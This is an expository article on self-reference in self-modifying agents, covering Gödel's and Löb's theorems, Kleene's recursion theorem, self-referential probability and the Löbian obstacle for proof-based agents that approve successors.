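# Agents that can act on their own code, and the self-reference problems in their probabilities

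## What are self-reference, incompleteness and coherent probability?

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions, including changes to the code it will use to make later choices. To judge such a change, the agent must work out what the altered program would do. That program is often nearly the same as the current one, so the agent ends up reasoning about something very like itself. Logicians studied this situation in the abstract long before it had any application. Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Stephen Kleene and Martin Löb showed what follows when a system of arithmetic can describe its own proofs, or when a computing machine can describe its own instructions. Most of their results are limits on what a system can prove, or even express, about itself.

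An agent seldom has a proof of everything relevant to a decision, so it also needs probabilities and a rule for using them to choose. The standard theory of probability and decision-making assumes a reasoner that has already drawn every logical conclusion from its beliefs. That assumption poorly suits a program that is still reasoning about a program.

### Sentences as numbers

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences. A machine must be able to check whether each line of a proposed proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves the sentence or its negation.

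PA is about numbers, so Gödel encoded sentences and proofs as numbers in order to express claims about them in PA. The scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives every symbol its own number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke ′ that means "plus one", and 5 for "=". It encodes a string of symbols as a single number by using the symbol numbers as exponents of successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so a code can be translated back into symbols. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the symbols 0 and ′, and 0′ is arithmetic's name for one. A proof is a list of sentences and gets a code in the same way, as does the text of a computer program. Any other scheme would work, provided a machine can translate in both directions. Logicians write ⌜A⌝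 for the code of the sentence A.

Checking a proof is now a calculation, so for a formal system F there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in F of the sentence with code y. The provability predicate Prov(y) abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". If F proves A, then some number n codes the proof, F proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) by calculation, and so F also proves Prov(⌜A⌝). But if F does not prove A, searching through all possible proofs cannot establish this, because the search never ends.

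### A sentence about itself

The diagonal lemma states that for any property A(x) expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence D such that F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). In words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D's code has the property. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* works by substituting a formula's own code into the formula.

A formula with one blank, such as "x is even", has a numerical code, and that number can itself go in the blank. The operation "take the formula with code x and fill its blank with the number x" is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let sub(x) be the code of the result. Now let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x)), let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence we get by filling the blank of B with k. Then D is A(sub(k)). Since k is the code of B, sub(k) is the code of B filled with k, which is D. F can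 prove that sub(k) = ⌜D⌝ by calculation, so F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

People often describe such a sentence as "saying of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on that phrase, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value. What follows needs only this equivalence.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem comes from applying the lemma to the property of being unprovable. This yields a sentence G with

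F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where "F ⊢" reads "F proves". Suppose F proved G. Then F would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), as explained above, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬G, so it would be inconsistent. Suppose instead that F proved ¬G. Then F would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of 0, of 1, of 2 and of every other particular number that it does not. Gödel excluded this odd case by an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence in 1936 for which plain consistency suffices. The theorem, then, is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted.

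If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true, since G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove it. Other systems can prove G. For example, adding G to F as an axiom gives a larger system that proves it trivially. But that system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognise.

Tarski's theorem applies the same construction to truth. Suppose the language of F contained a formula True(x) for which F proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not true", would supply a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). Since F would also prove True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, it would prove a contradiction. So no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language, although it can define its own provability. Gödel reached a version of this result first, in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency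 of a stronger theory inside arithmetic. He needed a notion of truth for the proof and encountered the liar paradox.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Someone who relies on F believes that whatever F proves is true. F cannot express this belief in a single sentence, because truth is undefinable in F, but it can express it separately for each sentence S as "if S is provable, then S", or Prov(⌜S⌝) → S. For which sentences S does F prove this statement?

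Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that F proves any such sentence. At the suggestion of Henkin, who refereed the paper, Löb put the result in a more general form, now called Löb's theorem: if F proves Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, then F proves S.

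The proof needs three facts about provability, the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states for PA. With □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝), they are:

- (D1) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- (D2) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (D3) PA proves □A → □□A.

The first condition is the calculation described earlier. The second is that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. The third amounts to the first condition stated inside PA. Now assume that PA proves □S → S. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

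1. B ↔ (□B → S). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B for which this holds.
2. □(B → (□B → S)). This is D1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → S). From line 2 by D2.
4. □B → (□□B → □S). From line 3, using D2 once more on the right-hand side.
5. □B → □□B. This is D3.
6. □B → □S. From lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → S. From line 6 and the assumption □S → S.
8. B. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so B follows.
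9. □B. From line 8 by D1.
10. S. From lines 7 and 9.

The construction resembles a paradox that Löb printed at the end of his paper. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose the quoted sentence is true. Then its truth implies A, so A is true. We have now shown that if the quoted sentence is true, then so is A, which is the quoted sentence itself. That sentence is therefore true, and so is A. In ordinary language, this argument would prove any sentence. PA cannot define "true", by Tarski's theorem, so the construction uses "provable" instead. Line 7 then needs the assumption to get from the provability of S to S itself, so the argument works only for those S for which PA proves the assumption.

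The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency. But ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is Löb's assumption with ⊥ in place of S. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1. The same argument shows that no consistent system that meets the three conditions can prove its own consistency. Such a system also cannot prove, for any sentence, that the sentence is unprovable. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would establish consistency.

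The result depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. Rosser's predicate counts a proof of A only if no proof of ¬A has a smaller code. If F is consistent, this predicate picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that F does prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. This is of little use for arguing from provability, because the ordinary steps of such an argument rely on all three conditions, and Rosser's predicate does not satisfy them all.

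Löb's theorem rules out general self-trust, because PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S, and then the assurance adds nothing. *Strange Loops*, an essay that follows self-reference from the liar paradox to artificial agents, takes this to mean that a system's reasoning about its own proofs ultimately reduces to searching for proofs. The theorem also creates the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent that acts on proofs and wants to build another like itself cannot in general approve a successor that relies on the same axioms.

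### Programs that have their own code

Programs have a counterpart of the diagonal lemma. The simplest example is a program that reads no input and prints its own text:

```
s = "s = @; print(fill(s))"; print(fill(s))
```

Here fill(s) is an operation of the programming language that replaces the @ in the text s with a quoted copy of s. It plays the same role for program text that sub played for formulas. The program stores a template, then prints the template with its @ replaced by a quoted copy of the template. Doing the replacement by hand gives back the line above, character for character.

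Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends this from printing to any task. In the version given in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024), for any program A there is a program R that, on any input w, behaves as A does on the pair (R, w). A programmer can therefore write "let r be my own source code" in any program, and a program that carries out this instruction exists.

We construct R using a program called Build. Given the text of a program M, Build outputs the text of a new program with two instructions. The first runs M on M's own text and calls the output r. The second runs A on r and the input w. Build only writes text, so it always finishes. We define R as the output of Build when it is run on its own text. R's first instruction therefore runs Build on Build's own text. By definition, that run outputs R, so r is the text of R. The second instruction then runs A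 on R's text and w.

Fenner uses the recursion theorem to show that no program can predict all others. Suppose a program D always halts and outputs whether a given program will accept a given input. We can then write a program R that obtains its own code, runs D on that code and the input, and does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about R on every input. The diagonal lemma produced a sentence at odds with a proof system. A program that contradicts a prediction of its behavior is closer to the position of an agent trying to foresee its own choice.

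Another of Fenner's examples connects the two theorems. A program R searches through all proofs in some formal system for a proof that R never halts, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, R would find it and halt, so the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, then, no such proof exists and R searches forever. "R never halts" is therefore true but unprovable in the system, which is Gödel's first theorem.

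### Coherent probabilities and expected utility

A reasoner who can neither prove nor refute a sentence may still find it likely or unlikely. Coherent probabilities are an assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences that respects logic. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, lists three conditions:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivial truth.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
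- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so that the probability of φ divides between the cases in which ψ holds and those in which it fails.

Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. The same condition ensures that a sentence is never more probable than one it implies.

The usual defence of coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a coherent agent never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to an equivalent sentence. For each sentence, it will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true, at a price equal to the probability it assigns. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on the first sentence for 0.6 and buys a ticket on the second from it for 0.4. Either both tickets pay out or neither does, so the agent loses 0.2 in both cases.

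Coherent assignments can also be described using models of a theory, which are structures in which all the theory's axioms are true. PA has many models. Some contain "infinite" elements besides the ordinary numbers, and in some of these an infinite element counts as a proof of 0 = 1, so the sentence "PA is consistent" is false there. According to a theorem that Yuan attributes, with some hesitation, to Haim Gaifman, an assignment that gives probability 1 to every sentence of a theory is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability measure over the theory's models, so that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random. Since each model makes every sentence either true or false, one can also use a measure over complete theories. A reasoner who gives "PA is consistent" probability 0.9 has put nine tenths of the measure on models where that sentence is true. If the reasoner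 later becomes certain of it, conditioning removes the other models and rescales the remaining measure.

Whatever PA proves is true in all of its models, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of PA's axioms must give every theorem probability 1 from the start. Such a reasoner could be unsure which model of arithmetic is the real one, but not about the result of a long calculation. Yuan's example is the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody has computed it, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. But PA proves which digit it is, so the coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other nine.

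More computing power would not remove the problem. Suppose a program could print the coherent probability of any sentence of arithmetic as an exact fraction, with probability 1 for PA's axioms. The sentences it gave probability 1 would form a consistent theory containing PA, and the program would decide which sentences belong to that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a diagonal argument that no consistent theory containing even a small part of PA is decidable. So no program, including an agent that is a program, can be fully coherent about arithmetic.

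Expected utility connects probabilities with choice. Let U(o) be a number that measures how good the agent considers the outcome o, and let P(o | a) be the probability of o given that the agent takes the action a, which is P(o ∧ a) divided by P(a). The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the rule is to take an action for which it is highest. Suppose an agent can keep an old sorting routine, worth 5, or install a new one, worth 10 if it works and −20 if it fails. If the new routine works with probability p, installing it has expected utility 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. At p = 0.9 this is 7 and the agent should install it; at p = 0.8 it is 4 and the agent should not. The two options tie at p = 5/6.

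In this example, p describes code that does not change while the agent reasons about it. If the new code instead replaces the agent's own decision procedure, p depends on choices that a near copy of the agent will make, perhaps after consulting probabilities of its own. The agent's present choice is also a fact about a program. If that program is deterministic and halts, its code and input determine its output, just as arithmetic determines the digit of π. A coherent reasoner with access to the code and input would therefore be certain of the choice before making it. This raises the question of what happens when the program is the reasoner's own.

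## How does acting on its own code make an agent's probabilities self-referential?

Consider an agent that can press a button and that contains a predictor, a routine that takes the text of a program and returns a probability that the program will press. The agent runs this code:

```
r = my own source code
p = predict("r presses the button")
if p < 1/2: press
else: do nothing
```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own source code, so an agent can ask a predictor for the probability p that it will press a button. An agent can be written to press the button if p is below 1/2 and do nothing otherwise. If the predictor returns 0.3, the agent presses and the right answer was 1, while if it returns 0.8, the agent does nothing and the right answer was 0. Every possible prediction is wrong by at least 1/2. A faster computer would not help, because the agent's behavior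 is trivial to work out once p is known.

Fenner's example of a program that defies its predictor involved a yes-or-no prediction. A program can also defy a predictor that hedges by giving a probability, because the code compares that probability with a threshold and takes a definite action based on the result. The threshold could be anywhere. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a statement that is true if you give it a probability of 29% and false if you give it 30%.

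Let PRESS be the sentence "r presses the button". The agent can work out from its own code that

PRESS ↔ P(⌜PRESS⌝) < 1/2.

This has the same form as Gödel's G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), with low probability in place of unprovability. Such a sentence can be constructed without a program. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adds a symbol for probability to the language of arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence π equivalent to "the probability of π is less than 1/2". A proof system can leave G undecided and remain consistent, but a probability assignment has to give every sentence a number, and the number it gives π is below 1/2 exactly when π is true.

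People can get into the same position. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't fake it. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence (her degree of belief) that she will get it is below 1/2.

### Rewriting the choice routine

In the button program, the programmer wrote the dependence on p in advance, but a self-modifying agent can add it itself. Suppose the agent's choice routine always presses the button. The predictor examines this routine and returns p = 1. The agent then replaces the routine with one that does the opposite of what p favours, so it does nothing. The prediction was correct for the routine the predictor examined, but the agent ran a different one.

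The new routine is just as easy to predict, so a second prediction gives p = 0. If the agent can rewrite itself again, it installs "press", and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 for as long as it keeps rewriting itself. Once it can make no more changes, a fresh prediction will be correct. The problem therefore affects predictions that the agent can still respond to by rewriting itself. To account for the rewrite, the predictor would have to examine the whole agent, including the part that does the rewriting. But the whole agent, like the button program, presses exactly when p is below 1/2, so predicting it raises the same problem.

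### Response functions and their fixed points

The response function f takes the probability p that an agent gives to an event and returns the probability that the event then has. A prediction is accurate when f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. On a graph, the fixed points are where f meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Suppose an agent installs a routine that presses with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the agent's own probability that it will press. If the agent is sure it will not press, it presses with probability 0.9, and if it is sure it will, it presses with probability 0.3. The only accurate prediction is the fixed point, where p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. The agent can approach this value by repeatedly replacing its prediction with the probability that prediction produces. Starting from 0.5, it gets 0.6, then 0.54, then 0.576, and each step multiplies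 the distance to the fixed point by 0.6. This method can fail even when a fixed point exists. In Greaves's own version of the promotion case, the chance of promotion is 1 minus Alice's credence that she will be promoted. A credence of 1/2 would be accurate, but if she starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting herself, she alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

For the button program, f is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards. It jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

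A belief can instead be self-fulfilling. Campbell-Moore describes a perfectly reliable yoga teacher who tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand, so you will manage it if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. Here f is 0 for credences below 1/2 and 1 for all others, so 0 and 1 are both fixed points. Someone certain of success and someone certain of failure would both be right, so choosing between the two credences requires some principle beyond accuracy.

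Finally, suppose the button program can randomise when p is exactly 1/2, pressing with any probability. Its response at that point is now the whole interval from 0 to 1. A fixed point is now a p that belongs to its own response set, so 1/2 is a fixed point. But the prediction is accurate only if the program presses half the time when p is 1/2, so something has to select that value from the interval.

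Two theorems explain the pattern. Both concern a set K that is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 meets these conditions, and so does the n-dimensional cube, whose points represent an agent's possible probabilities for n events.

- Brouwer's theorem (1911): every continuous function from K to K has a fixed point.
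- Kakutani's theorem (1941): suppose F assigns to each point of K a non-empty convex subset of K, and the graph of F is closed, so that any limit of points on the graph is also on it. Then some p belongs to F(p).

For a single probability, Brouwer's theorem has a short proof. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

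| Case | Response to p | Which theorem applies | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining response | 0.9 − 0.6p | Brouwer: f is continuous | 0.5625 |
| Button program | 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | Neither: f jumps at 1/2 | None |
| Handstand | 0 if p < 1/2, otherwise 1 | Neither: f jumps at 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| Button program that may randomise | 1 below 1/2, 0 above, anything from 0 to 1 at 1/2 | Kakutani: closed graph, convex sets | 1/2 |

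The handstand has fixed points although its response jumps, so continuity is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. The button program shows why Kakutani's theorem requires both a closed graph and convex response sets. The original program responds with 1 at 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, but with 0 at their limit, so its graph is not closed. If we let the program either press or not press at 1/2, without randomising, the graph becomes closed. But the response set at 1/2 is then {0, 1}, which is not convex and does not contain 1/2, so there is still no fixed point. Letting the program randomise at 1/2 expands that set to the whole interval [0, 1], which makes 1/2 a fixed point.

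Both theorems also need K to contain every real number in the interval. For example, the continuous response f(p) = 1 − p² has only one fixed point, (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. That number is irrational, so a program that stores probabilities as exact fractions can get arbitrarily close to the accurate probability but never store it.

### Accuracy against coherence

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that if no probability for π is accurate, the best credences are incoherent. He was challenging James Joyce's 1998 defence of coherence, which holds that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. We can score credences in a sentence and its negation by counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, squaring the gap between each credence and the truth, and adding the two squares. By this measure, for any incoherent pair, some coherent pair has a lower error whether the sentence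 is true or false.

An agent with credence 0.5 in π and 1 in ¬π has an error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if π is true and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 if it is false. The coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75 have errors of 1.125 and 0.125. These are lower in both cases, so the first pair is irrational by Joyce's standard.

Caie replies that one of these cases cannot arise. If an agent lowers its credence in π to 0.25, π becomes true, and the agent's error is 1.125. An error of 0.125 would require π to be false while the agent's credence in it is 0.25, which is impossible. Caie therefore scores each pair of credences, x in π and y in ¬π, only in the situation that would result from holding it.

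- If x < 0.5, then π is true and the error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25.
- If x ≥ 0.5, then π is false and the error is x² + (1 − y)². This is lowest at x = 0.5 and y = 1, where it is 0.25.

A coherent agent must have y = 1 − x. Its error is then 2(1 − x)² in the first case and 2x² in the second, and is lowest, at 0.5, when the agent gives both sentences a credence of 0.5. (Campbell-Moore averages the two squares instead of adding them, which halves all these figures but doesn't change their order.) So if an agent should minimise the error it will actually have, it should give π and its negation credences that add up to 1.5.

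Campbell-Moore accepts the arithmetic but rejects the rule, partly because of its other consequences. Under the rule, an agent should have credence 0.5 in π and 0 in a trivially equivalent sentence such as "π and π". For a sentence that is true exactly when its credence lies between −1/4 and 1/2, the best score comes from a credence of −1/4, unless we ban negative credences for some other reason. The rule's recommendations also depend on how we measure error. For example, a sentence δ might be true exactly when the agent's credence in δ is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while the agent's credence in ¬δ is at least 0.2. If we measure error by summing squared errors, the best credences are 0.6 in δ and 0.2 in ¬δ. If we sum absolute errors, they are 0.5 and 0. In Joyce's original argument, by contrast, a wide class of measures all lead to coherence.

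Another of these objections concerns Caie's further argument that coherence conflicts with knowing one's own credences, which would be a second reason to give up coherence. For a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at most 1/2, Caie's rule recommends a credence of 1/2, which makes the sentence true. But the agent then has a credence of only 1/2 in the claim that its credence in the sentence is at most 1/2, so it still lacks self-knowledge after giving up coherence.

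Campbell-Moore's alternative draws on Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of adopting a credence from the accuracy of the credence itself, judged from the agent's present point of view. On their account, an agent's credences should fit the world, and the agent gets no credit for changing the world to fit them. Suppose an agent gives π a credence of 1/3 and knows this. It can work out that π is true, so the most accurate credence in π, as far as it can now tell, is 1. But if it moves to 1, π becomes false and the best credence appears to be 0. Moving to 0 makes π true again. The self-rewriting agent went through the same loop. Campbell-Moore finds stable states when an agent's opinion can be a set of probability functions instead of a single one. For example, if the opinion contains both 0 and 1, correcting the 0 gives 1 and correcting the 1 gives 0, so the set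 stays the same.

This reply is convincing about what credences are for. An agent that gives π and "π and π" different credences gets a better score but worse guidance, since its decision could depend on which of the two sentences it happened to consult. But Caie's question still matters for an agent that can write numbers into its own memory, because adopting a credence is then an action with effects. Betting losses cannot settle the dispute in favour of coherence either, because the agent loses at least 1/2 whatever its credence p in π. If p is below 1/2, a bookmaker who knows p buys a ticket on π from the agent for p and collects 1. Otherwise the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket for p. Campbell-Moore concludes that in these cases an agent should not bet at the odds its credences suggest.

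### Knowing that one is an anti-expert

Suppose Alice's opinion about whether she will be promoted is reliably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives Roy Sorensen's definition of an anti-expert. Someone is an anti-expert about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or do not believe it and it is true. Other people can consistently believe that Alice is an anti-expert about her promotion, but she cannot if she knows what she believes. If she believes she will be promoted, the first half of the definition contradicts that belief, and the second half contradicts her knowledge that she holds it.

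In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. They extend Sorensen's point to degrees of belief, and to people whose knowledge of their own beliefs is good but imperfect. Even modest self-doubt can be incoherent. If you are more than 99% confident of a claim, and know that you are, you cannot coherently also think there is more than a 5% chance that you are highly confident of a falsehood, because that would mean giving the claim's negation more than 5%. Egan and Elga advise staying coherent and not believing that you are an anti-expert. If you find evidence of anti-expertise, they think you should conclude that you *have been* an anti-expert and revise your opinion accordingly.

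The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the fault belongs only to a past self, the present self has no reason to change its mind. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further and describes cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

The advice has a more basic problem when the agent is a program, and Campbell-Moore raises the same problem about π. Alice might reasonably refuse to believe the story about her boss, but the equivalence between π and its own low probability is a theorem of arithmetic, so an agent certain of arithmetic must accept it. Similarly, the link between the button program's prediction and its action follows from its source code, so an agent that has its code and reasons correctly will discover that it is an anti-expert about the button.

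The conflict also arises without the sharp threshold at 1/2. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter derives a contradiction for a sentence equivalent to "the rational credence in this sentence is 0". The derivation uses little more than the principle that one should give no credence to a claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0".

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about cases of this kind. But a program still needs an instruction for what to do when the predictor returns no number. Suppose the instruction is to do nothing. The agent can read that instruction too, and work out that it will not press if it suspends judgment. This gives it a strong reason to assign pressing a probability of 0, but if it does so, it presses. Suspending judgment therefore works only if the agent doesn't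 make this inference, which it can easily make.

### Would a rough self-model avoid the problem?

People predict their own behavior without simulating their brains. Someone rehearsing a difficult conversation, for example, imagines roughly what they would say. An agent could likewise consult a small model of itself that takes little compute to run. The model's predictions would sometimes be wrong, but it would not need to contain a full copy of the agent, so the circularity seems to disappear.

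The problem remains even with a crude model M, as long as the agent's code can use M's output. Suppose a program obtains its own code, runs M on it to get a probability q that it will press, and presses exactly when q is below 1/2. M is wrong about this program by at least 1/2, just as the exact predictor was. The argument requires only that the prediction be available before the choice, not that it come from a faithful simulation. A crude model is easier to contradict because it takes less time to run. If M needs an hour and the agent must act within a minute, the agent cannot use M's answer, and M may well be right. M can also avoid being contradicted by returning only "somewhere between 0 and 1", which gives the agent no information.

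Approximation helps when the response is continuous. For f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the fixed point is 0.5625. A model that returns 0.6 is wrong by only 0.06, since the event then has probability 0.54. The error is always 1.6 times the distance from the fixed point, so a slightly better model makes a slightly better prediction. For the button program, the error is always at least 1/2, however much the model is refined.

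Imprecision can also help if it affects how the program reads the prediction. Suppose the agent sees p only after uniform random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction is added. As p rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the probability that the agent presses falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and p = 1/2 is accurate. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the accurate prediction is about 0.318, slightly above the threshold, and less noise would bring it closer. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a similar answer to its 30% statement, in which the agent has limited knowledge of its own probabilities: it is sure that its probability is very near 0.3 but unsure on which side.

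### Contrived cases and real ones

The button program has no practical use, and most choices do not depend on predictions about them. If pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth nothing, an agent that maximises expected utility presses regardless of what it expected to do. Its response function is constant at 1, so the accurate prediction is 1.

Self-reference can arise without anyone intending it. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate named Smith who remarks during a campaign that he puts little trust in any statement the next Prime Minister makes that day. Smith then wins, so his remark is a claim about his credence in the remark itself, though nothing in its wording shows this. One could ban such sentences with a hierarchy of languages, each able to mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. But then no language in the hierarchy could state a general rule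 such as "all tautologies have probability 1" for every sentence. Restricting the language an agent reasons in also would not stop its code from reading a number in memory and acting on it.

A maintenance rule that looks sensible can have the same structure as the button program. Suppose an agent sorts records every night with a routine that fails one night in five, and has a slow backup that never fails. The agent switches to the backup whenever it assigns a probability of at least 0.05 to the sorting failing that night. If it assigns less than 0.05, it keeps the old routine and the true probability is 0.2. If it assigns 0.05 or more, it switches and the true probability is 0. No prediction is accurate, because the prediction determines which routine runs. The agent can avoid this by basing its decision on the probability of failure *if it keeps the old routine*. That probability is 0.2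 whatever the agent predicts for the night, so it switches and can then accurately assign a probability of 0 to the sorting failing.

That remedy fails when the outcome depends on the forecast. Suppose a rival can read p and guards the button whenever p is at least 1/2, and the agent gains only by doing what the rival did not prepare for. The agent then does best to press exactly when p is below 1/2, so the button program is a reasonable strategy. Game theorists deal with such contests by letting the players randomise, and in 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game then has an equilibrium. Here the agent presses with probability 1/2, and the rival gains nothing by knowing it. A deterministic agent cannot randomise in this way if the rival can read and run its code.

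## Why can an agent that relies on proof not simply trust a successor with the same axioms?

An agent could avoid assigning probabilities to its own future choices if it rewrote itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such an agent. A Gödel machine contains an ordinary program that deals with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs about the machine itself. The axioms used in these proofs describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, how the environment may respond, what counts as reward, and the full text of the machine's initial software. That text includes the axioms, so they must describe themselves, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

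The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of a target theorem:

u(run the rewriting program at time t) > u(do not run it at time t),

where u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, with computing time counted as a cost. Once the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

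According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, the machine is not being short-sighted when it takes the first rewrite it can prove beats its current code. The alternative is to continue searching, which might turn up something better later, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now beats waiting for any later rewrite. It does not show that the new program is the best one possible. The machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one, and Schmidhuber accepts this limit because he argues that humans could not do much in such cases either.

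The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that a formula can express the utility function. Consistency alone does not make every proved statement true. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it proves a falsehood. The safer assumption is that the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only truths. An outside observer can simply assume this about the machine, but the machine needs a similar assumption when it considers a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher, since the new version will act on whatever that searcher proves.

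Many rewrites don't require an agent to trust its successor's proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most by pressing a lever at every step, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should drop the set-up and start pressing. The new program proves nothing, so the machine doesn't have to trust its proofs. Proving that new code never writes outside its own memory doesn't require such trust either. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs attach proofs to their modifications, given recent progress in verification and large language models, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate". The difficulty arises when the new code will itself use proofs to decide what to do.

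### Approving choices that the parent cannot foresee

An agent that could work out every move of its successor in advance would gain little by building it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did not know which moves it would play. *Vingean reflection* explains that they could still conclude it would try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent should be able to trust a successor on such general grounds, without predicting its exact actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley made this a research topic because, according to its *New report* (2015), agents that can improve themselves may far surpass human intelligence, so the initial agent has to reason reliably about its later versions.

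Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 with agents that act only on proof. The current agent, called the parent, and its successor, the child, both use the theory T and want to achieve a goal G. The parent takes an action only if T proves that taking it will achieve G, and the child applies the same rule to its own actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called these tiling agents because, if each could approve a child of the same design, the design would repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

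Building the child is an action, so the parent needs a proof that it leads to G. The obvious argument runs as follows.

1. If the parent builds the child, the child will take some action b.
2. The child takes b only with a proof, so T proves "if the child does b, then G".
3. What T proves is true, so if the child does b, then G.
4. The child does b, so G.

The parent can establish step 2 by reading the child's code, and step 1 as well if the child always does something. The argument fails at step 3. Let S(b) be the sentence "if the child does b, then G", and write □ for "T proves", as before. The parent needs □S(b) → S(b) for each action b the child might take, but by Löb's theorem T proves this only when it already proves S(b).

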